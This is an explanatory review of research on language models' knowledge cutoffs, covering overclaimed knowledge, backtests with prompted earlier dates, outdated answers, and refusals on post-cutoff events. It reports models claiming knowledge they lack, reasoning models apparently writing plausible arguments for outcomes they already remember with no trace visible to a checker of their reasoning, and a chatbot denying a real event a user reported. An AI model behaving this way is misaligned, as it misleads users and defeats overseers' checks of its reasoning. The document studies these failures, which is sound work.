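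After these adjustments, GPT-5 still knows much more than it claims. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o claim to know about as many facts as they seem to recall, while Llama-3.3-70B claims to know more than twice as many. The small Qwen3-8B overclaims even more. It claims to know 71% of the facts but gets 36% of the controlled ones right, not far above chance.

A model can claim to know the right number of facts but be mistaken about which ones it knows. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, answers correctly on 48% of the facts it claims not to know. GPT-4o's "I do not know" is much more informative. Its accuracy is 39 percentage points higher on facts it claims to know than on others from the same period, compared with 8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2.

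GPT-5 is right on 61% of the facts it disclaims knowing, but that figure combines two periods. Up to the third quarter of 2024, when its knowledge of these facts ends, it is right on 75% of the facts it disclaims. After that, it disclaims practically every fact and is right on 33%. For a model that hasn't seen the outcome, 33% is a better baseline than random guessing, since following a trend can beat it.

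Some of GPT-5's denials may be more reasonable than they seem. The gap between its accuracy and its claims to know is largest for share prices, where it picks the right value 59% of the time but claims to know it only 5% of the time. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 but chose the correct $55.51. A person might recognise that price among four options but not recall it to the cent, and could fairly say "I don't know". Claims and accuracy are much closer for Federal Reserve decisions, which have only three possible outcomes. Qian and colleagues tested only multiple-choice claims and acknowledge that free-form ones may behave differently.

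### Claims that outlast knowledge

Qian and colleagues also date the end of each model's knowledge. They take its accuracy on the controlled facts from 2015 to 2020, B, and the chance score, C = 0.27, and set a threshold halfway between them:

T = C + ½ × (B − C).

A model's knowledge ends in the last quarter in which its average accuracy over two quarters stays above a threshold, T. For example, if a model scored 0.67 in the earlier years, T would be 0.47. The claim boundary marks the end of the model's claims in a similar way.

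| Model | Knowledge ends | Claim boundary | Self-reported cutoff | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | July–September 2024 | July–September 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July–September 2024 | October–December 2024 | July 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | January–March 2023 | April–June 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | April–June 2021 | January–March 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

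GPT-5's dates agree well, although it wrongly denies knowing many facts from before them. Llama-3.3-70B continues to claim knowledge of facts for seven quarters after its accuracy falls to about chance, and its self-reported cutoff is three quarters later still. DeepSeek-V3.2 shows the reverse mismatch, reporting a cutoff of July 2024 but claiming to know facts from the last quarter of that year. A model's answer about its cutoff is evidently separate from its claims about individual facts.

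The exact quarters are uncertain because each quarter after 2020 has only about 30 controlled facts, which gives an average over two quarters a margin of error of roughly 12 points from chance alone. When Qian and colleagues lowered the thresholds from a half to a third, Llama's gap stayed at six to seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six, so the result for Llama is much firmer than the one for GPT-4o.

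The largest disagreement is between tests. LLMLagBench's news questions put the end of Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge in September 2023, more than two years after FinDendro's date. Both dates can be right, because a model's knowledge of news and its knowledge of exchange rates can end at different times. Many outlets report a major news event and repeat it for months, whereas few texts mention the average exchange rate for a given month, so the model may have had little chance to memorise recent figures.

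The difference also affects Jia's estimate of December 2023 for the closely related Llama 3.1 70B. That estimate depends on what the model claims to recall, so it would be too late if the model claims to recall events more recent than those it knows about.

Anyone looking up exchange rates with Llama-3.3-70B should not rely on it for rates after mid-2021. Tests of its forecasting should use the later date, because knowledge of the news can reveal financial outcomes. A model that hasn't memorised a bank's share price can still "predict" that the price will fall if its training data covered the bank's collapse.

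### Telling a model to answer as of an earlier date

Researchers who test a model's forecasting often can't wait for new events, so they run a backtest, in which the model predicts past events. If the training data includes those events, the researchers may tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. FinDendro's fourth prompt tests this with the instruction "Assume that today is" followed by a date.

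The instruction cut the share of GPT-5's answers that claimed prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, while accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. The share fell from 33% to 4% for GPT-4o and from 63% to zero for Llama-3.3-70B, also with almost no change in accuracy. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose from 37% to 46%.

The fall in claims follows the instruction, since someone living in May 2023 couldn't know June's inflation rate. But the model still chooses the figure it learned in training. Within the period covered by its training data, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. On later facts its accuracy was 39%. A researcher who saw only the results for the earlier period would mistake GPT-5's recall for an ability to forecast.

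Asking the model which outcomes it already knows doesn't solve the problem either. Qian and colleagues removed every fact that GPT-5 claimed to know when asked to recall it. This left 46% of the controlled facts from its knowledge period, and the model still got 75% of those right.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested the same kind of instruction on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A typical question asks whether Russia and Ukraine will have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. The nine models answered 201 questions whose outcomes came before all their cutoffs and up to 276 whose outcomes came after. (These add up to the 477 in the abstract, although the paper's description of its data says 470.)

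Each forecast gets a Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, while a forecast of 90% for something that happens gives 0.01. If an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 worked, the models should do equally well on both groups of questions.

The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the groups overall, ranging from 91% on business questions to 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events such as elections are harder for a model to ignore.

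The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues checked how human forecasters did in the first two weeks after each question opened. The forecasters' Brier scores were 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011. Li and colleagues contrast this with a gap of 0.13 for the models, but that seems to be the gap without the instruction. The gap with the instruction, calculated from the published group averages, is about 0.07, still more than six times the human gap.

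A comparison of two models supports the same conclusion. On questions resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, whose stated cutoff is September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions resolved after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with 0.21 against DeepSeek's 0.23. DeepSeek's advantage in late 2024 is therefore probably due to training data that included some of the outcomes. However, DeepSeek's cutoff is unclear. Li and colleagues give December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, while Qian and colleagues record no published date and find that the model's knowledge of financial figures ends in September 2024.

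Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. Li and colleagues also had the models reason in writing before giving a probability, and used GPT-4o to check the text for references to anything after the date in the instruction. About 98% to 99% of the texts contained none, but the gap in scores remained. Three models trained specifically for reasoning made such references slightly less often but had a larger gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the other six.

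Li and colleagues think this training teaches models to write a plausible argument for an outcome they already know. The three models, which include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, may instead remember more outcomes than the others. Three models are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### When the instruction seems to work

Prompted cutoffs look better when the question asks directly for the information that the model should ignore. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested three kinds of question:

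- **Changed facts:** who is the US president, with a cutoff in 2022? The model should answer Joe Biden. The average success rate was 82.5%.
- **Word meanings:** what does "TikTok" mean, with a cutoff around 2010? The model should describe the sound of a clock. The average was 70.0%.
- **Indirect consequences:** in what year will the Tokyo Olympics take place, with a cutoff in 2018? The model should say 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them. The average was 19.2%.

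The last kind is the closest to forecasting, where a model has to ignore both an outcome and everything that led to it. Reasoning models did better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72%, depending on the wording of the instruction, and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o succeeded on no more than about 20%.

This is consistent with the larger gap that Li and colleagues found for reasoning models. A model can work out that the Olympics follow a four-year cycle and pick 2020 over 2021. But when it has to give a probability, its memory can still raise or lower the number without appearing in the reasoning.

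The scoring in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* is also lenient. For facts and consequences, the model passes if it switches to the other of two options. For word meanings, it passes if its definition moves even slightly closer to the older meaning. Random changes in wording would therefore pass about half the time, which makes the 70% less impressive.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the instruction by having the model first restate its assumed cutoff and then recall a relevant fact from before it. On indirect consequences, GPT-4o's rate of correct answers rose from 51% to 66%. Asking the model instead to think step by step lowered the rate to 25%, perhaps because it then brought up the later events.

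Asai and colleagues' starting scores differ greatly from those in the earlier paper. With the same basic instruction and measure of success, GPT-4o passed 57% of the questions about consequences in their test, compared with 14% in the earlier paper, and 65% of the questions about changed facts, compared with 86%. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without the instruction, but that doesn't obviously explain why one score rose and the other fell. The success rates are therefore a weak guide to how well such a prompt will work elsewhere.

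They also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with assumed cutoffs up to nine years before each event. The new prompt raised success from 72% to 90%. But the correct answer under these cutoffs is always "No", so a model that denied every event would score 100%.

### Choosing a safe test period

Instructions don't remove what a model knows, so a backtest needs events that the model hasn't seen. Researchers often use events after the stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that this date may cover only the pretraining data, and that post-training data can contain some newer information. The paper suggests leaving a margin of a few months after the cutoff. But developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs, so this margin may extend to the release date.

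Qian and colleagues recommend measuring a model's cutoff on facts from the relevant field and adding a margin. This works without a published cutoff date and can allow longer test periods. But for Llama-3.3-70B, a test period based on the measured cutoff for financial figures would include two years of events covered by news in its training data. Starting the test period after the model's release date avoids this problem but leaves very few events for testing a new model.

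Another option is a model trained only on text from before a fixed date. Qian and colleagues tested three families of such models, with cutoffs between 2014 and 2022. All were small, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters where the size is known. Their accuracy on FinDendro was between 25% and 30% both before and after their cutoffs. These models don't leak later outcomes, but they contain too little information about earlier ones to replace a large model.

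## Why models give an outdated answer when they hold the newer one

A model can name a former office holder even though it has learned who the successor is. Its training text comes from many years and names several holders of the same post, and an ordinary question doesn't specify which one the user wants. Adding a date to the question often gets the model to give the newer name, but putting the same date in the system prompt often changes little.

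### Several holders in the same training text

Angela Merkel was chancellor of Germany from November 2005 until Olaf Scholz replaced her in December 2021. A model with a cutoff in early 2023 is trained on sixteen years of articles that call Merkel chancellor and little more than one year of articles that call Scholz chancellor. Many of the older articles use the present tense, as do old copies of web pages, so the question "Who is the chancellor of Germany?" resembles many more sentences about Merkel than about Scholz.

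One way to see how a date can help is to treat the undated question as a mixture of the same question asked in different years:

P(a | q) = Σ P(y | q) × P(a | q, y), summed over the years y.

Here P(y | q) is the weight the model gives year y when asked question q, and P(a | q, y) is the probability of answer a given that year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the Merkel years 70% of the weight and the Scholz years 30% when the question has no date, and that for either period it names the right chancellor 95% of the time and otherwise names the other one. It then answers "Merkel" with probability 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68. If adding "as of 2022" to the question raises the weight on the Scholz years to 95%, that probability falls to 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.10.

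The model has learned the same things about the two chancellors in both cases, and only the weights on the years differ. A real model doesn't calculate such weights separately, but the example shows why an outdated answer doesn't prove that the newer fact is missing. On evolveQA, models often picked the current answer from a list after writing an outdated one, which also suggests that they can hold the newer fact, although guessing explains some of these correct picks.

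### Training a model towards a given year

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to change the default year. They used Wikipedia tables to make 20,148 undated questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They then compared each model's answers with the correct answers for every year, scoring the word overlap from 0 to 100.

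Llama-2-70B has a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct answers for 2019. It scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022, and 55.9 when each response could count for whichever year it fitted best. The higher score is inflated because a response has up to 24 years in which to be right, but it shows that many of the answers that were wrong for 2022 had been correct at some earlier date.

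The researchers next trained the model on 5,000 questions with the answers that were correct in 2022. They chose questions that the model had already answered correctly, or nearly so, in at least one of ten tries, because they wanted to change which year it answered for, not teach it new facts. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages and contained no date. The score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9, while the best-fitting-year score hardly changed, going from 55.9 to 55.4. So the model gave about as many answers as before that had been right at some time, but more of them were right for 2022.

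Prompting without any training did almost as well, scoring 27.4 when Zhao and colleagues added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five worked examples from that year. To check that the training had not just taught the model the format, they repeated the training with answers from randomly chosen years, and the shift towards recent years generally disappeared.

Of the six target years tested, 2019 gave the best results, ahead of 2021 and 2022. The paper's explanation is that the training data contain too little text about the latest facts. The choice of questions made this worse. Each question had an average of 15.6 different answers over 24 years, so a typical answer was current for only about a year and a half. Far more text is written about an answer that stays current longer, such as a head of government who serves for five years.

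Zhao and colleagues also couldn't establish whether the model had ever read the 2022 answers. Some of the gap that remained after training may come from a preference for older facts, and some may come from facts the model never learned.

### Checking that the newer name is available

To separate these two possibilities, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, kept only facts for which a model gave the newer name a reasonable probability. They took 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairs and head coaches. They tested four base models, which have had pretraining but not the post-training that produces an assistant.

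For each handover, the researchers used an undated question, such as "Who is the head of government of Germany?", and one with a date from the newer holder's term, such as "As of 2022, who was the head of government of Germany?". They measured the mean log probability the model gave to the tokens of each holder's name, rather than having it write an answer.

The researchers kept a handover in the analysis for a particular model if the newer name scored at least −3, or about 5% per token, on the dated question. They counted it as a conflict if the older name scored higher without the date and the newer name scored higher with it. They then tried two other prompts on the conflicts. One put a short date, such as "In 2022:", before the undated question, and the other told the model to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact.

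| Model | Handovers kept | Conflicts, among those kept | Restored by a short date | Restored by asking for the current fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28% | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 65% | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

A specific date worked better than a general request for recent information in all four models. But the 61% to 81% range doesn't measure how often a date helps with outdated answers in general, because Hossain and colleagues tested the short date only on conflicts, which they defined as cases where a dated question with different wording already put the newer name ahead. In the remaining 19% to 39% of conflicts, the newer name was no longer ahead after this small change of wording.

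Conflicts between newer and older facts were also a minor part of the problem in these small models, where missing or weak knowledge seems more common. Across all 8,746 handovers, including those that failed the 5% test, the older name scored higher on 53% to 54% of undated questions, or roughly 4,700. Dating the question put the newer name ahead in only 209 of these cases for the smallest model (about 4%) and 642 for Llama (about 14%). In many of the other cases, the model may know neither name well, since 53% is close to chance.

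The 5% test is also easier to pass than it sounds. A three-token name passes if the model gives the first token a probability of 0.1% and the other two 90% each, because the mean logarithm is (−6.9 − 0.1 − 0.1) / 3, or about −2.4. The end of a name is often easy to predict from its beginning, so a name can pass even if the model would almost never start writing it. When Hossain and colleagues let the models write freely, they often wrote a definition instead of a name, and neither a date nor any other method reliably got them to name the newer holder.

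The researchers paired each holder of a post with the next, so the "newer" holder may not be the current one. A handover from 2010 still counts even if three more people have held the post since.

Conflicts were most frequent for heads of state, at 7% to 24% depending on the model. In the three larger models, they peaked for handovers in 2020 and 2021, and Llama, which has a later cutoff than the others, also had many from 2022 to 2024. Both patterns make sense if conflicts occur when a model has learned the newer name but has seen it much less often than the older one. It is plausible that models answer with the name they saw more often, but Hossain and colleagues tested this only indirectly, because they didn't count names in the training data.

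The models rarely had conflicts on the same facts. At least one model had a conflict on 1,287 of the handovers, but all four did on only six. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared only 38. Hossain and colleagues suggest from this that the recency of the training data matters more than a shared design. The raw counts exaggerate the difference, because the Qwen models had fewer conflicts to share. As a percentage of the smaller model's conflicts, the overlap is about 37% for Mistral and Llama and 18% for the two Qwens.

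### What a date changes inside the model

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 in these four models. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Hossain and colleagues changed these activations to find out how a date affects the answer.

In one experiment, researchers ran the dated question and copied the activations of its last token at a single layer. They then ran the undated question and inserted the copied activations at the same position. At the best layer, this switched the model's preference to the newer name in 72% to 85% of conflicts. In every model, the layers that worked well were all in the upper part and extended to the last layer.

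By the last layers, a model has almost finished computing its next token, so copying the activations from there is close to copying the dated answer itself. The experiment therefore shows roughly by which layer the date has had its full effect, but not where the model stores the older fact.

Another experiment used one fixed change for many questions. The researchers averaged the difference between the dated and undated activations over many conflicts, then added a multiple of this average direction to the activations of undated questions. This restored the newer name in 29% to 62% of conflicts. A random change of the same size restored it in 18% to 31%, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any way. The evidence that the specific direction matters is strong for Qwen-2.5-7B (62% against 18% for the random change) and weak for Mistral (29% against 24%).

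Hossain and colleagues restored the newer answer in 32% to 54% of conflicts on posts they had not used to calculate the direction, but they also changed 15% to 22% of answers that had no conflict. They don't propose this as a fix, because putting a date in the prompt works better. A classifier trained on the activations was also little better than chance at recognising which questions had a conflict, so a developer wouldn't know when to apply the change.

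### A reform that changed thousands of answers at once

Hossain and colleagues compared the probabilities that small base models assigned to two supplied names. *ViAdminShift* tests what current assistants write, and all its changed facts come from Vietnam's administrative reorganization in July 2025. Vietnam combined 52 of its 63 provinces into 23 larger ones, leaving 34 in all. It also abolished all 696 districts and cut the number of wards, the smallest units, from 10,035 to 3,321. Every ward in the merged provinces now belongs to a new province, often one with a different name.

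A typical question, in Vietnamese, gives an old address and asks for the province. Hòa Hiệp commune, for example, was in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province and is now in Ho Chi Minh City. The questions covered 80 wards whose province had merged into one with a different name. Each question had three versions: one with no cue, one that began "as of" a month and year after the reform, and one that began "after the 2025 reorganisation".

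The researchers counted a model as knowing the reform if, when the question mentioned the reorganisation, it gave only the new province for at least half of the wards. Of 67 models, 20 passed, including OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, xAI's Grok-4.7 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not. The true number may be higher, because the researchers excluded three models for returning too many empty answers, and two of those models would have passed.

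Without a cue, 14 of these 20 models gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the wards. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 52%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 51%, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, whose chat template supplies the current date, for 55%. GPT-5.5 gave only old provinces, even though a check showed that it had the current date on the service the researchers used.

Adding a date to the question was often enough to correct this. With a date, six models gave only the new province for every ward, and eight did so when the question mentioned the reorganisation. The date helped some models much less. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave only the new province for 20% of the wards with a date and 78% when the question mentioned the reorganisation. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45% and 68%.

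The researchers fixed the pass mark and this main comparison in writing after a pilot but before scoring the final questions. They decided on many of the finer analyses later, so those are better treated as leads to check.

Some models look better in a post hoc analysis that counts any mention of the new province than they do in the headline result. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone for only 2% of the wards, but 86% of its answers mentioned it. It usually named the old province first and then added that the province had changed. A user who reads the whole answer gets the right information, but a program that extracts only the first name usually gets the outdated one. Outside the Claude family, answers with both names were rare, so most outdated answers gave the user no warning.

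The old province may not be a wrong answer, since someone who asks about a ward in an abolished district may want the province that went with it. To test this, the researchers asked about wards by their new names and left out the district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers, so their earlier answers seem to have followed the old address in the question. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of names that had also existed before the reform, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for 49%, so the wording of the address doesn't explain these two models' outdated answers.

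A model may also hold one updated fact about a reform but lack a closely related one. When the prompt mentioned the reorganisation, Opus 5.5 could name the new ward for 65% of renamed wards and GPT-6 for 40%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and two others could name the new province for 68% to 84% of wards but the new ward for at most 4%.

### Controls for guessing

A model that knows nothing about the reform might still guess that a province has merged when the question mentions a reorganisation, and some of its guesses would be right. The researchers therefore included wards whose province kept its name, so the correct answer is the same before and after the reform. A cue that brings out real knowledge should not change the model's answers for these wards.

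Neither cue changed accuracy on these wards by more than 3 points for GPT-6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the larger Claude models. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 lost 18 to 21 points because they reassigned wards to an unrelated neighbouring province. Dating the question made these two models more accurate on changed facts but less accurate on unchanged ones, and a test without controls would have missed the second effect.

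The models that failed the knowledge test could still guess some answers correctly when the question mentioned the reorganisation. MiniMax-M3 rose from 0% to 43% on the changed wards, and two MiMo models from Xiaomi reached about 20%. When the question gave only a date, all three scored between 1% and 8%. Giving only a date is therefore the fairer test of what a model already knows, because it doesn't reveal that anything has changed.

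A larger set of 7,995 questions distinguishes changes to wards from changes to provinces. Without documents, seven small models that didn't know about the reform answered 73% to 91% of questions correctly where neither the ward nor its province had changed. Where both had changed, they answered 0% to 1% correctly, and 88% to 95% of their answers were outdated. The high scores on unchanged wards are weaker evidence that the models know the geography, because each of those questions contains the name of the unit it asks about.

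### A date in the system prompt or in the question

Companies often put the current date in the system prompt, as Anthropic does in its apps. In a post hoc experiment on 80 changed wards, *ViAdminShift* compared this placement with putting the date in the question itself. The questions left out the old province so that a model couldn't copy it. With a neutral system prompt and no date, the models in the main comparison gave only the old province for 78% to 100% of the wards.

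The table shows the share of answers that still named only the old province when the models were given a date. "Reasoning" means the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Position of the date | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "Today is" a date, in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models; 19% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 31% for Claude Opus 4.7 | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3; 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
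| "As of" a date, in the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models; 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% for seven of eight models; 31% for Muse-Glimmer |

Moving the date into the question reduced outdated answers most for GPT-6 without reasoning, by 74 points. For HY4, a Tencent model, they fell by only 8 points, which could be chance. In a repeat with 300 wards, the drops were 12 points for HY4 and 76 for GPT-6.

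The position of the date matters more than its wording. The two rows of the table differ in both, so the researchers also swapped the wordings. Putting "Today is" in the question reduced outdated answers for six of eight models. Putting an instruction to answer "as of" the date in the system prompt helped only three and made GPT-5.6-Terra worse by 12 points.

Giving the date through a tool didn't help much either. The researchers offered six models a function that returns the current date, without telling them to use it. Five never called it. GPT-6-Luna called it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province each time it did. When the researchers supplied the function's result themselves, or put the date in an earlier message, models without reasoning still gave outdated answers 69% to 99% of the time. GPT-6-Luna applied the date in most of its answers only when it could reason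 and the prompt told it to call the function, which reduced outdated answers to 29%.

Muse-Glimmer's chat template includes a hidden statement of the model's training cutoff and the current date. With that statement, the model named only the new province for 55% of the wards. When the researchers removed it, that share fell to 9%, and 89% of the model's answers were outdated. With a date from before the reform, 99% were outdated. An evaluator who changes the template can therefore make the same model look well informed or years behind.

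### When old and new documents appear together

The preference for older facts could also affect a model that has the newer answer in its prompt. The researchers gave 12 models one passage from before the reform and one from after it, either both from Wikipedia or both written from a template. Seven small models that didn't know about the reform gave outdated answers to 14% to 30% of questions, compared with 2% to 19% when they saw only the new passage. Printing each passage's date above it reduced outdated answers by at most 4 percentage points.

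Five models that did know the reform gave outdated answers to at most 5% of the questions that came with both passages. These were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer. Knowing the newer fact may help a model choose the right passage. But the five also differ from the others in size or maker, and larger models may simply be better at reading the passages.

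The style of the passages also seems to affect the answer. When the old passage was a short template and the new one an excerpt from Wikipedia, the small models gave outdated answers to 32–62% of 220 questions, and the other five models did so for 1–16%. The template states the old province plainly, while the Wikipedia text may make the new one harder to find, so models may have followed the clearer passage rather than the later one. All of these figures come from single runs.

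### Why the effect of a date varies

The benefit of giving a model the date varies widely between studies. *ViAdminShift* reports that stating the date and the model's cutoff brought mostly small gains on WikiRecentChanges, a 2026 test by Wallat and colleagues with about 2,400 facts that changed in 2025. A date hint also changed accuracy little on evolveQA. But adding a date to the question about Vietnam's wards raised several models' accuracy from nearly zero to 100%.

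How much a date helps depends largely on whether the model has learned the newer fact. In the earlier formula, a date can change only the weights on the years, P(y | q). If a model has read little or nothing about a 2025 handover, P(a | q, y) for the new name is low for every year, and changing the weights won't make the model give that name. This may explain the small gains on WikiRecentChanges, which covers recent changes. Hossain and colleagues reported success on handovers they had selected because a date worked, and the largest gains in *ViAdminShift* come from models that had passed a knowledge test.

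A model may also give an outdated answer because it read about a change but didn't learn well how the newer answer connects to the date. Claude Haiku 5.5 named the new province far more often when the question mentioned the reform than when it gave only a date. With reasoning turned on, the share of date-only questions on which it named the new province rose from 20% to 94%, perhaps because it could first recall the reform and then apply it.

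Reasoning alone doesn't remove the preference for the old answer. On undated questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only the new province for 51% of the wards without reasoning and 9% with it, partly because it often named both the old and new provinces when it reasoned. Reasoning seems to help mainly when the prompt contains a date.

The effect of the date's position is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that a date in the question restricts the question to that date, whereas a date in the system prompt only describes the present. "As of March 2026, which province is this ward in?" has one correct answer. If the prompt says "Today is 1 March 2026" and then gives an old address, the province that went with that address could still be an acceptable answer. The training data may also contain many sentences that tie a date to a fact, but few passages in which a date several paragraphs earlier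 determines the answer. Nobody has tested either explanation directly.

An older date in the system prompt does seem to affect models' answers. When the researchers set it to 1 January 2025, every model gave the old province for 80% to 100% of the wards. Most also did so with no date, but Claude Opus 5.5 then gave the old province for only 6%. A system prompt that nobody updates could therefore make such a model's answers worse than having no date would, although telling a model to pretend the date is earlier often fails to hide what it knows.

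Some of the improvement is unrelated to time, because adding a meaningless phrase to the start of the question also helped. It raised the share of answers that put the new province first from 65% to 92% for Opus 5.5 and from 58% to 78% for Sonnet 5.5. The gains were this large only when the question included the old province. Without it, the phrase added at most 8 points, while the Vietnamese word for "currently" worked as well as a date for both models and for Fable 5.1. A test of dated prompts therefore needs a control prompt with an equally long phrase and no date.

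Small differences between prompts may also be noise. In *ViAdminShift*, overall rates moved by up to 10 points when the researchers repeated the same run, and adding the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" moved individual results by up to 45 points. The 80 changed wards come from only 24 old provinces, so one province that a model knows well can affect several answers. The researchers calculate that a set of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. GPT-6's 74-point drop is far larger than that, but many of the differences between models are too small to detect reliably.

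## How models answer questions about events after the cutoff

A date in the prompt can't help a model answer questions about an event after its cutoff, because the model never learned about the event. Some models decline up to 99% of such questions if the prompt allows it. Others usually give a wrong answer, and a few have told users that a real event never happened.

### Four kinds of response

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and announced that it had captured President Nicolás Maduro and flown him out of the country (Garcia Cano and Toropin, Associated Press, 2026). Suppose someone then asks a model where Maduro is, and the model has no search tool and training data that end in 2024.

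| Response | Example | Appropriate if the model can't check? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | It has no information about January 2026. | Yes |
| Fabricated answer | Maduro is on a state visit to Portugal. | No |
| Extrapolated answer | Maduro is in Caracas, governing as president. | Only with the date of the information |
| Denial | The United States has not captured Maduro. | No |

The first three examples are invented. The denial, which a model would give if the user mentioned the capture, is close to what ChatGPT wrote that day.

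An extrapolated answer presents earlier facts as if they were still current. It can be more useful than a refusal if it includes a caveat, for example that Maduro was president of Venezuela when the model's information ended, in 2024, and that this may have changed. A model that denies Maduro was captured also rejects something the user has just reported. Without search, a model can fairly respond that it has no record of a capture, but it has no evidence that there wasn't one.

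The categories overlap a little. For example, the reply that George Foreman is still alive is an extrapolation, but it also rejects the premise of a question about when he died. Pęzik and colleagues warn that their grader may give this reply a high score because it is reasonable given the training data. Guesses can also be right by luck. A model that knows nothing about the 2025 US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula has a 50% chance of naming the winner when asked which of them won.

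### How often models decline

LLMLagBench, the news test by Pęzik and colleagues, records refusals as well as scores. The table gives the share of questions each model refused about events after the last detected drop in its knowledge. Each row compares two models from one family. The makers of the Nova, GPT-4o and Claude 3 models don't publish their sizes, so for these the "smaller" model is the one sold as the lighter version.

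| Family | Smaller model | Refused | Larger model | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 13% | 27B | 46% |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | 28% | 120B | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 81% | 70B | 86% |
| Amazon Nova | Lite | 86% | Pro | 91% |
| GPT-4o | mini | 96% | full | 99% |
| Claude 3 | Haiku | 97% | Opus | 96% |

Gemma 3 4B had the lowest refusal rate of all the models with a detected drop, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 99%, had one of the highest. Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models refuse less and are therefore more likely to make things up about recent events. The two Gemma models fit this conclusion well, but in the other five families the gap between smaller and larger models is at most 5 points, and in Claude 3 the smaller model refused more. Mistral's small Ministral 8B refused 92% of the questions. A model's developer seems to affect its refusal rate more than its size does,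 probably because companies differ in how they train models to decline.

A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model can identify which events are new to it. Ministral 8B refused 80% of all questions, including those about events well before its cutoff. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused 87% and had so little knowledge that the test detected no drop in it. Grok-4's refusal rate is more informative because it rose from 6.5% for events before its knowledge ended to 77% for later events.

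The published averages also imply a minimum rate of wrong answers for some models. Each answer scores 0, 1 or 2, and Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.14 after its drop, so at most 14% of its answers scored above zero and at least 86% scored zero. Refusals made up only 13% of its answers, so at least 73% were attempts that got nothing right. The same calculation gives at least 49% for GPT-OSS-120B and 41% for Gemma 3 27B. The scores don't show which of these wrong answers were fabrications, extrapolations or denials.

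### Refusals that come from the prompt or from training

LLMLagBench instructs the model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. People rarely add such an instruction to their questions, so models may decline to answer less often in everyday use than the table shows.

Training also affects how readily a model answers. Pęzik and colleagues compared Mistral Small 3.2, a model with 24 billion parameters, with PLLuM, a version of it given further pretraining. The original model attempted only 15 of the questions about 2025 and got all 15 wrong. PLLuM answered more freely. Of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, it got full marks on 20 (7.9%), partial marks on 10.7% and zero on 81.4%. Pęzik and colleagues attribute the full marks to guesses and grading errors.

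A test that counts only correct answers would rank PLLuM above the original on these questions, although it gave far more wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, argues that this kind of scoring rewards confident guessing, because a refusal earns the same zero as a made-up answer. Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c. A guess with probability p of being right is worth making only if

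p > c × (1 − p).

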